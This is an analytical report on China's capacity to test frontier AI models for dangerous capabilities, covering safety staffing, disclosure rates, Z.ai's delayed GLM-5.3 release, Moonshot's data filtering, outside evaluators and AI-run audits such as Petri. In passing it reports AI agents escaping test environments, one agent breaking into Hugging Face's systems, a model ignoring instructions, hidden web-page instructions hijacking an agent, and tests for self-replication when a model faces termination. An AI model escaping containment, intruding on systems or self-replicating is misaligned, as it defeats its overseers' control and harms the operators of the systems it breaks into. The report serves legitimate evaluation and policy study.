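Offensive cyber skills are probably easier to find. Early in 2026 several Chinese agencies warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in the country. The industry ministry's vulnerability database listed certain versions as risky, and the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. China evidently has security experts who understand how attackers exploit AI agents. They could build a simulated network faster than most machine-learning researchers, though they would need help eliciting the model's best performance.

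Evaluation design is the hardest skill to recruit for because it is not an established profession. A lab can look for a virologist or a penetration tester by job title, but someone at the lab has to know what a good dangerous-capability test looks like to recognise a person who can design one.

### Movement between China and other countries

China could gain experienced evaluators if people returned from abroad. Chinese-origin researchers, defined in these studies as people who took their first degree in China, form a large part of the American AI workforce, but few established ones go back. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper accepted at NeurIPS that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities,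 and three were in other countries.

Ten returnees can still make a big difference. Two founded companies, and one of those founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Two others took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train others. If safety specialists return at the same rate, about five out of a group of 50 in the United States would go back to China over six years. The study didn't look at safety researchers separately, and their rate could be lower because most of the organisations that specialise in frontier safety are in the United States and Britain.

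Younger Chinese researchers increasingly start their careers in China. The Carnegie Endowment found that 69 per cent of Chinese-origin researchers at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022. Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained in China. This gives Chinese labs more people to recruit, but fewer of them will have worked with anyone at OpenAI, METR or AISI. The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in the Carnegie study, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

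Political barriers slow the movement of people in both directions. Since 2020 Britain has required security vetting for Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI, and American authorities have looked more closely at Chinese researchers' backgrounds, according to 80,000 Hours. Visa restrictions have made it difficult for MATS, an American programme that trains new safety researchers, to bring in Chinese scholars. 80,000 Hours also warns that people who work for Chinese organisations under US trade restrictions, such as Z.ai and the Beijing Academy, may later find it harder to work with American partners.

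These barriers probably affect mid-career people more than the best-known researchers. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li argues that elite researchers may still have the connections and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says, meaning the knowledge that people pass on by working together. Evaluation design depends heavily on this knowledge.

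China is trying to attract foreign researchers, with little success so far. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire from abroad, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Carnegie Endowment found only one American-origin researcher in China for every 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States. Most jobs in China also require good Chinese, which rules out many foreign safety specialists. ByteDance can avoid some of these problems by hiring in San Jose, but a start-up without an American office can't.

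Tse's career shows what a returnee can contribute. He studied at Tsinghua, worked on AI governance in Britain, and around 2019 advised OpenAI from outside on how to release its early language models. He then returned to Beijing and founded Concordia, which has since helped Shanghai AI Lab write a framework for managing severe risks.

### Pay, status and training

A researcher who moves from capability work to safety may give up a well-paid career. New AI jobs in China offered an average of 61,764 yuan (US$8,760) a month in the first ten months of 2025, according to Caixin Global. No comparable average exists for safety jobs. A large company can match the pay, and ByteDance has promised its safety team ample computing capacity, which would remove one common reason to prefer capability work.

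Money is a bigger problem outside the companies. Nick Corvino, who writes about China and AI, argued in an October 2026 essay that limited philanthropy and a lack of established full-time jobs leave independent safety researchers with few options. According to EconoTimes, he wrote that they have "basically no money". Official and charitable statistics can't confirm this. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has published the share that went to AI safety.

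Foreign funders can't easily fill the gap. Chinese law requires foreign non-profits to either register an office in the country or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, with the money passing through the partner's bank account. Corvino thinks these rules favour work inside established institutions, which fits Concordia's finding that 20 of the 28 key groups are at universities.

People therefore usually enter the field through a university. 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to join an academic lab that already does safety work, and to gain experience at a strong graduate school or company in any country. This route produces good researchers, but it takes several years and rewards publishable results. Short fellowships could retrain experienced engineers much faster, as MATS and similar programmes do elsewhere, but the fellows would need funding. The number of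 people who complete a fellowship or course in frontier safety in China each year is unknown.

A 2023 forum post, also titled *AI Safety in China*, recommended making safety prestigious by overpaying researchers and letting them tell their friends. The writer, who had worked only at smaller companies and admitted to possible bias, thought that leading researchers would often change jobs for enough money. If so, the money Z.ai has promised for interpretability could quickly bring people into that field.

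### Scarce or unhired

A lab that wanted to build a safety team today could probably find most of the people it needed. Under the illustrative budget used earlier, a lab with four releases a year would need about 12.5 full-time evaluation staff. That is less than 5 per cent of the 280 people who might work mainly on frontier safety in China, and the lab could also retrain some of its own engineers. If all nine leading developers built such teams at once, they would need about 113 people, or 40 per cent of the 280. At the low estimate of 140, they would need four-fifths of the field, and university groups would have few people left to train new specialists.

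Only some members of a team need to be experienced. If each of the nine labs needed three people who had already run dangerous-capability evaluations, they would need 27 in total. By the low estimate, China has 30 such people, so the labs would need almost all of them, including those at the outside organisations that now test the labs' models. One lab could hire three without much trouble, but if all nine tried, the last might find nobody left.

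So far the labs have sought far too few specialists to reach that limit. ByteDance's ten vacancies are the only clearly identified recruitment drive for frontier safety among them. People become experienced evaluators by running evaluations, and not many will get to do so until more labs ask for them.

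## Whether larger labs with more chips test more

If a shortage of staff limits safety testing, a company with tens of thousands of employees should test its models more than a start-up with a few hundred. It can spare a dozen engineers without abandoning a product, and it can outbid a start-up for the few experienced evaluators in China. If a shortage of chips is the limit, the largest companies should also test more, because Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all run large data centres. If these companies do test more, it will be hard to tell whether staff or chips made the difference, but if they don't, both explanations look weaker.

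### A count of 857 releases

The analysis that Thorbecke cites is the broadest review of Chinese safety disclosures. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published it in October 2026. It covers 857 model releases by the nine leading developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The main figures come from Reuters' account, which China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, gives more detail on the method. SemiAnalysis counted only published results for a specific version of a model, on subjects such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities, and excluded companies' general statements about their safety practices.

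| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A launch document covering cyber or biological capabilities | 3 | 0.4% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Thirteen releases are in neither the group of 31 nor the group of 813. They may have come with some safety information but no result for the specific version released.

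Sixteen of the 31 results appeared after the model's release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Researchers can still use a late result, but it cannot influence the decision to publish an open-weight model's weights. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and are improving fastest, 93 per cent had no published results.

Only three launch documents in nearly six years covered the abilities that matter most for frontier safety. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of them, according to SecurityLab.

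Neither news account breaks the totals down by company. A breakdown of the nine launch results might reveal little about whether larger labs test more, because there are so few results. Suppose the four platform companies made 600 of the 857 releases, or 70 per cent, and every release was equally likely to come with a result. The start-ups would still account for five or more of the nine about one time in ten, by chance. Lopsided totals are even more likely in practice, because a company that publishes safety results for one model will probably do so for the next.

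### Published results and actual testing

The 813 releases without a disclosure may include models that their developers tested privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025. SemiAnalysis's count can also miss tests by outside groups. In July 2025 the think tank CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has identified high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of its results. Outsiders cannot match an anonymous result to a release, so SemiAnalysis could not have counted it.

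Publication can also make a lab's testing look better than it is. A developer that spends an afternoon running a public refusal benchmark gets the same credit in the count as one that spends two months testing on a cyber range.

Counting every release equally probably penalises the large companies. If a platform company releases 200 models, including small versions for phones, speech models and image tools, and publishes safety results for its five flagships, its disclosure rate is 2.5 per cent. A start-up that releases 20 and publishes results for two has a rate of 10 per cent, although it has published fewer results and may have skipped its strongest model. The count's starting date adds to the problem. Almost no developer anywhere published dangerous-capability tests in 2021 or 2022, and DeepSeek and StepFun, which date from 2023, have no releases from those years to lower their rates.

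Assessing whole companies avoids the problem of minor models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than the other Chinese companies it covers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba has far more employees and money than Z.ai, so size evidently doesn't guarantee transparency. But all three received an F for risk assessment, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

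### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It postponed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wrote in its announcement that "selected security partners will first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings," as quoted in WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, shared Inferential Gap's view that this was a first for a Chinese lab, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

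The main reason for the delay seems to have been a jump in the model's hacking ability. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws but had not planned such a large improvement in exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2.

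*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, lists eight outside organisations that put Z.ai's model through red-teaming trials: Tsinghua University, Nankai University, Qi An Xin, Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun, Cloudbreak and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. They evidently began before the launch, since Z.ai announced the findings alongside the model. The article doesn't identify the security partners who evaluated the model during the two-week delay, but they may have been the same organisations.

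If eight outside partners each assigned three people for two weeks, they would supply 48 person-weeks, a third of the 144 that the illustrative budget allowed for testing one release. Z.ai would still need its own staff to choose the partners, control their access, interpret the findings and fix the model. Those tasks take fewer people than running every test in-house, and its existing employees could probably do them.

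The partners' tests probably needed little compute compared with training. At launch, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million tokens (small chunks of text) of new input, $0.26 for input the system had already stored and $4.40 for output. If each partner used 2 billion tokens of new input, 20 billion of stored input and 1 billion of output, which is a lot for a small team, the bill at list prices would be $12,400 per partner, or about $99,000 for all eight. Any further post-training to strengthen the model's refusals would have needed more compute, but Z.ai hasn't said how much it did.

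Tencent's role complicates the comparison between large and small companies. It is one of China's biggest technology groups, but experts at its Xuanwu Lab helped Z.ai, a much smaller competitor. In a count of safety staff by company, those experts would be listed under Tencent, even though Z.ai shared the benefit of their work. A small lab can therefore do more testing than its headcount suggests, at least in cybersecurity, where China has many established firms to ask. It would have more trouble finding eight partners for a biological evaluation.

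The trials were also a narrow test of safety. Finding 2,436 flaws in other people's software is useful evidence of a dangerous capability, but it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker or whether the model would obey its user. In late October, the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests by Irregular, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, tested the released safeguards and judged them weak.

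Two extra weeks and several partners were therefore not enough to produce strong safeguards. A shortage of experienced testers could explain this, but so could the short deadline or the difficulty of protecting any model whose weights are public, which Z.ai acknowledged.

GLM-5.2 is a useful comparison because the same company, Z.ai, had released it as an open-weight model only two months earlier, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and that its safeguards were mixed. If Wagner is right, Z.ai did not publicly delay those weights on safety grounds. The company's workforce and chip supply can't have changed much by mid-August, but its models' ExploitBench score had more than doubled. Z.ai's caution seems to have followed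 its models' capability more closely than its resources.

Z.ai may have been responding to public alarm as much as to its own test scores. That summer, AI agents from several developers escaped their test environments, and one of OpenAI's broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Even so, Z.ai responded without first building a large safety team.

When work is important to its products, Z.ai also makes up for a shortage of engineers by replacing some of their labour with compute. To expand its training programme, the company wanted more environments, or simulated workspaces with tasks for the model, than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to build them. For some tasks, the agents also built the graders that score the model's work. Z.ai relied on a grader's scores only if the grader had passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

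### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

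The filter's effect looks modest against that earlier score. The new model improved by 48 percentage points with the filter and would have improved by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks as it would have unfiltered (19 per cent instead of 9.5), but it was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

This is not surprising, because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. A model that understands memory errors well enough to fix them has learned a lot about how to exploit them. Removing all of that material would damage the coding ability that customers pay for. Somebody at Moonshot had to decide what to remove, which takes some knowledge of cybersecurity, but one or two experts could write the rules and check samples, and data engineers could do the rest. Most developers already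 filter their training data for quality, so Moonshot probably had much of the software it needed.

Filtering needs some compute, though far less than training. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text, while running one takes two. (Active parameters are the ones a model actually uses for a given token.) Suppose a lab checks all its training text with a small classifier of 1 billion parameters, then trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on it:

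classifier: 2 × 1 billion = 2 billion operations per token

training: 6 × 50 billion = 300 billion operations per token

The filter then adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of training. These sizes are assumptions, not Moonshot's figures, but the conclusion would hold for any classifier much smaller than the model.

Measuring the filter's effect could take much more compute. The cleanest method is to train the model twice, once with the suspect material and once without it, but no lab short of chips would do this for a full training run. Moonshot may have compared two versions of a shorter post-training stage, or estimated the effect from smaller models. If it used smaller models, the 9.5-point drop deserves less confidence, because a difference measured on a small model might not hold for a large one.

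Moonshot appears to have done the work itself, whereas outsiders ran the trials of GLM-5.3. Moonshot's technicians had called safety research overrated, so a small lab can apparently act on a specific danger even if its staff have little interest in the wider field. Those technicians may also have cared about hacking all along.

Capability may have mattered here too. In July, American and British government testers jointly evaluated the earlier Kimi K3. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. CAISI notes that the testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison measured maximum ability, not what the public could use. Moonshot had much more reason to worry about cyberattacks with the next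 version, which scored 90.5 per cent unfiltered, than with Kimi K3.

### xAI and the limits of having chips

Elon Musk's company xAI runs some of the world's largest AI clusters. Its models are close to Z.ai's in capability: in August 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60. If a shortage of chips were the main reason for weak testing in China, xAI should be far ahead of Z.ai on safety.

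Yet its D-minus for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's July index was only slightly better than Z.ai's F.

A general shortage of specialists is also a poor explanation for xAI's grade. The company can afford high salaries, and it recruits in a country with several of the leading frontier-safety organisations. If its safety team is small, the most likely reason is that its managers haven't made the team a priority, though experienced evaluators may also not want to work there. A lab with a poor reputation for safety may struggle to hire specialists even when the country has plenty, and this could happen to a Chinese lab as well.

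The grade doesn't reveal how many safety specialists xAI employs. The comparison is therefore better evidence about chips than about staff.

Meta also has plenty of chips, and it has made more visible progress. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a safety framework that explains in more detail how it identifies risks and models threats. Meta's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, now also cover factors that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta has a much bigger workforce than xAI, which fits the idea that larger companies do more. But Meta has also faced years of pressure from regulators and the press over its social networks, which could explain the difference just as well.

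### Other differences between the labs

Whether a lab publishes its models' weights affects which safety measures outsiders can see. When Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the delay made news. A company that never publishes its weights can spend two extra weeks on testing without the public noticing. Platform companies that keep some of their best models closed may therefore get less credit for caution than start-ups that publish everything.

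Any comparison also has to account for capability, because a lab with a weak model has fewer dangerous abilities to test for and could reasonably do less testing than a lab of the same size with a strong one. DeepSeek and Z.ai were close in capability in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. A fair comparison of the two companies would use those two models and leave out GLM-5.3, which is considerably better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2.

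Money and customers also affect what a lab gains from safety work. Z.ai may have lost very little revenue by delaying the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing. Subscribers could still use the model through Z.ai's coding plan for $18 to $168 a month, and developers could pay for each request. According to eWeek, the company kept its most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Rival hosting companies couldn't offer the same model at a lower price until the weights were public. A start-up that earns nothing from its own service would not have this advantage.

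Foreign users give Z.ai another reason to look careful. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agent, after safeguards prevented leading American models from helping. The chief executive of Vercel, an American web-hosting company, said his engineers had tried GLM-5.3 as a bug scanner. Businesses like these may want evidence that a Chinese model is safe before they rely on it. A company that sells mainly to Chinese consumers has to satisfy China's content rules first.

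Z.ai also has a reason to impress shareholders, and it had already advertised its safety commitments in its prospectus. Launching GLM-5.3 let it present a model as both powerful enough to be dangerous and responsibly managed, which might appeal to investors. A private company with the same staff and model might have kept quiet about the testing, though this doesn't make Z.ai's testing insincere.

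Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of size, chips, capability, openness, foreign sales and stock-market listing statistically, especially as several of these go together. Repeated outside tests would at least make comparisons independent of what each company chooses to publish. Artificial Analysis began one such series, its Safety Index, in December 2026. The index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks for getting around refusals. A high score would show that a developer had trained its model well, but not that the developer had ever tested what the model could do with its refusals removed.

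Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, as the two GLM releases show. ByteDance may soon provide a better case. Its size and business are unlikely to change much while it fills the ten posts on its new safety team, and it has promised the team plenty of compute. If its next flagship model is released with dangerous-capability test results, which earlier ones lacked, the new specialists will be a plausible reason. That would also mean that ByteDance's thousands of engineers had not been enough until managers assigned people to do the testing.

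## Whether outside evaluators and automated tests can fill the gap

ByteDance can fill ten safety posts without taking people away from its products. A lab of 300 people can test its models with fewer of its own staff by letting outside organisations do it or by handing much of the testing to AI systems. Both already happen in China on a small scale.

### China's outside evaluators

Shanghai AI Lab publishes some of China's most demanding tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes its February 2026 round, which covered 13 models. Eight came from Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai), but none from DeepSeek. The tests addressed five areas of risk: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, and agents that develop unsafe behavior as they add to their own memory and tools.

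For the cyber tests, the lab expanded its set of simulated environments to 32. In each one, a model has to find a weakness and write a working attack by itself. The lab also gave the models hacking puzzles. They solved many of the easy and medium ones but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. In the self-replication test, the model faces a threat of termination, and testers check whether it installs a working copy of itself on another machine. These tests are dangerous-capability evaluations because they measure what a model can do as well as what it will agree to say.

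Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, over time. It tracks four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia's post about the launch, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. *AI Safety in China* reported that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. A small lab could use the platform to learn where its models are falling behind, but it would learn less about how dangerous they are, because some of the tests measure only refusals.

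The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance covers the widest range of topics. Its *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including some of DeepSeek's, for 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech to power-seeking. Nearly all the models did well on ordinary content safety and much worse on dangerous science and on agents acting without supervision. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary V3.2. A developer that tests only its main model could easily miss a difference like that.

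CAICT, the state-backed institute, works most closely with industry. It says it built its safety benchmark with more than 30 organisations and has over a million test items. The benchmark first covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics. A 2025 update has five categories, including frontier risk. Many of CAICT's tests still concern content safety. In a joint test with Ant Group, 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive subjects, ChinAI reports. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT has observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

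### CAICT's ratings of 15 models

In July 2025 CAICT published its ratings of 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the results:

| CAICT's risk rating | Number of models |
|---|---:|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models therefore had a medium or high rating. CAICT's test set for coding models contains more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 attack methods. CAICT created the items by writing malicious requests around code from open-source projects. A high rating suggests that a model often complies with such requests, not that the resulting code would work against a defended network.

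CAICT left out most of the names, so readers can't tell whether either of DeepSeek's models was rated high-risk, though they can deduce that at least three of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium, because only six models in total had any other rating. A company that knew its own result could still fix its model, so anonymous testing may improve safety without informing the public. Anonymity may also persuade more companies to take part.

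For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. A company in a voluntary scheme can enter its safest model and leave out the one it is worried about.

In mid-2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT was still publishing new results for its benchmark every quarter. SuperCLUE-Safety and Flames had received no updates since January 2024 and December 2023, respectively. Without people to maintain it after launch, a benchmark soon covers only old models.

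### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these evaluators belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. The association brings together universities, state-backed research centres and institutes under the industry ministry. It lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, conclude that its main job is to represent China in international discussions. It also advises the government.

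CnAISDA does not test models itself, but its members Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did so before they joined and still do. Singer and colleagues say the quality of some of this testing is unclear. In June 2025 they saw few signs that CnAISDA would take on domestic work, so a small lab could not simply send it a model and ask for a full evaluation.

A year later, Triolo saw more of a division of labour among the members and the institutions around them. In Graylin and colleagues, he describes Shanghai AI Lab as building the technical tools for testing, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter and how to set standards. He thinks the remaining challenge is to combine these strengths into a trusted national system for independent evaluation. Until then, a lab that wants good cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests may have to approach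 several organisations.

### Access before release

Most public testing by these organisations happens after a model is available. Liu and colleagues included models released before 31 January 2026. Their Moonshot model dated from September 2025, and their Z.ai model was GLM-4.7, which the company had replaced with GLM-5.1 by late May. Foreign organisations also test Chinese models after release. The US government's CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's models, and FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, has tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the company published the weights.

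Three weeks is quick for an outside evaluation, but by then thousands of people may have downloaded the weights. If the evaluators find a serious problem, the developer can only warn those users and make the next version safer.

Publishing the weights makes outside testing easier. Anyone with enough chips can examine DeepSeek's models, fine-tune them and remove their refusals without asking the company. This may be why outsiders have run so many tests on models from DeepSeek, which shows few signs of having a safety team. To do the same before release, an evaluator needs the developer to hand over the weights, its most valuable unpublished asset.

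Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that auditors of open-weight models need this full access because attackers will have it too. They call for developers to simulate malicious fine-tuning before release, and they recommend third-party audits for any model that surpasses the best closed ones. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests when training methods or a model's abilities as an agent change materially.

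Five of the framework's authors work at Concordia and three at Z.ai. Z.ai's involvement is a sign that a Chinese lab is at least willing to endorse strong outside testing. Four months earlier, Z.ai had said it had no official safety framework of its own to publish. The framework makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to following them. It also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

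Developers sometimes bring in outsiders. Z.ai's security partners worked on GLM-5.3 before the weights were released, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of V4 Pro. But Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab has legal authority to demand early access to a company's models, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. According to ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government.

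This matters most for labs that are reluctant to test, because they can refuse an outside evaluation. Labs that want one can already ask for it. Outside evaluators can therefore make up for a shortage of staff more easily than for a lack of interest. The government could change this quickly if it chose to, since it already requires a content-safety assessment before companies launch a public service.

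### Evaluators with other interests

Shanghai AI Lab trains its own models, including the InternLM series. This gives its staff experience that helps them test other models, but it also makes the lab a competitor of the companies whose models it tests. A start-up may hesitate to show an unreleased model to an institution that could learn from it. Triolo points out that the lab is a developer, a government-supported research institute and a commercial operation as well as a potential evaluator.

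The other organisations have their own ties to the labs. In its report on safety governance, CAICT acknowledges support from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and it runs its benchmark with the industry's help. Concordia wrote one risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab and another with Z.ai, whose models Concordia's platform also covers. These ties are a reason for several organisations to test the same model and publish their methods. They don't show that any result is biased, and an evaluator with no contacts at the labs would get little access.

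### Whether evaluators compete with labs for staff

An outside evaluator can take specialists away from the labs. Liu and colleagues' report has 21 authors. If most of them helped design or run the tests, one institute employs a large part of the 30 to 100 people in China who might have evaluated a leading model for dangerous abilities. A start-up looking for three experienced testers would probably try to recruit from this group.

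Adding up the evaluators' staff also overstates the supply of safety specialists. ForesightSafety Bench comes from the Beijing Institute, but 18 of its 21 authors also list a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and some of them presumably do other research there.

Even so, a specialist at a shared evaluator can serve more than one company. Suppose that testing one release takes 144 person-weeks, as in the earlier illustrative budget, and that half of this time goes into designing the tests. Nine labs that each do everything themselves would need:

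9 × 144 = 1,296 person-weeks

If one outside team designs the tests and all nine labs use them, the total falls to:

72 + (9 × 72) = 720 person-weeks

That is a saving of 44 per cent. The evaluator could save the labs more by also running the tests, though the total work in the country would stay the same. The split between designing and running tests is an assumption, and the saving would be smaller if every model needed its own tests.

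Shared tests can leak into training data, which makes them less reliable for every lab at once, and any danger their designers overlooked will go untested everywhere. But when experienced people are this scarce, nine hurried and inexperienced teams would probably do worse than one good team. Outside evaluators also train people who may later join a lab, so competition for staff is less of a problem over several years than in any one hiring season.

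A lab can't hand all the work to outside evaluators. Someone inside has to arrange access, explain how the model works, read the findings and persuade managers to delay a release if the results are bad. One or two experienced employees could do this at a company the size of DeepSeek. Without anyone in that role, a company might not understand which parts of even an excellent report were urgent.

### How an AI-run evaluation works

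Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, shows how much of a test AI systems can carry out. A person first describes in a few sentences what to look for, such as whether a model that manages a factory's paperwork would help its boss hide a safety defect from an inspector.

An AI system called the auditor turns this instruction into a detailed situation for the model under test, called the target. The auditor writes the background, plays the boss and invents whatever the target sees. If the target searches the company's files or sends an email, the auditor makes up the files or the reply. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. In a well-run test, the target has no obvious sign that the factory is imaginary.

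When the conversation ends, another AI system, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. People then read the conversations with the most worrying scores. A researcher can test hundreds of situations this way in the time it would take to write and conduct a few by hand.

This method is best for testing how a model behaves. It is poor for testing whether a model can break into a real network, because an auditor that invents the network can't be sure whether an attack would have worked. Testing that ability requires real software with real flaws. AI agents can help build it, but mistakes in the software can make the results meaningless.

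Shanghai AI Lab already uses AI systems to test and improve other AI systems. In its manipulation tests, one model tries to change another model's opinion, and the testers measure how far the opinion moves. Liu and colleagues developed a training method that reduced these shifts by up to 62 per cent. In another of their systems, one set of AI agents attacks a piece of software and another set repairs it, over many rounds.

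ByteDance's new safety team plans to automate its search for vulnerabilities. Z.ai has used AI agents to build and grade training tasks, and much of that engineering would be useful for safety tests. There is no public record of any of the nine leading developers using Petri to decide whether to release a model, though they could be doing so privately, since the tool is free to download.

### What still needs experts

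AI agents could take over much of the routine work of an evaluation, such as watching the runs and restarting those that crash. METR's measurements, which Liu and colleagues cite, suggest that the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every seven months.

An agent that succeeds at each task half the time cannot reliably run a whole evaluation. If an evaluation consists of five tasks in a row and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, it has about a 3 per cent chance of completing all five (0.5⁵). A person who checks the work after each step can greatly improve those odds, but the lab still needs that person.

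Agents can also struggle to adapt when something goes wrong. In Shanghai AI Lab's hacking puzzles, they typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they rarely managed to debug their work or switch to another plan. Those results are from early 2026, and newer models are probably better at this.

Building a safety test takes a lot of this kind of correction. If an agent builds a faulty simulation and doesn't notice, a lab could release the target model because of its low score.

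Grading also needs expert checks. Suppose an automated evaluation produces 2,000 conversations, of which 20 contain dangerous behaviour. The automated judge correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 1,980, or 99. A human reviewer then receives 117 flagged conversations, of which 18 contain dangerous behaviour, and won't see the two that the judge missed unless the lab also checks a sample of the unflagged conversations.

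Reading 117 conversations at ten minutes each takes about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000, but the reader has to know the subject well.

Experts also have to choose which harms to test for, check that the scenarios are realistic and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CAICT considers current methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate, and it describes companies' own ability to test specialised models as uneven. An automated tool would let a weak team run many more tests but would not make it better at choosing them.

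### Models that recognise tests

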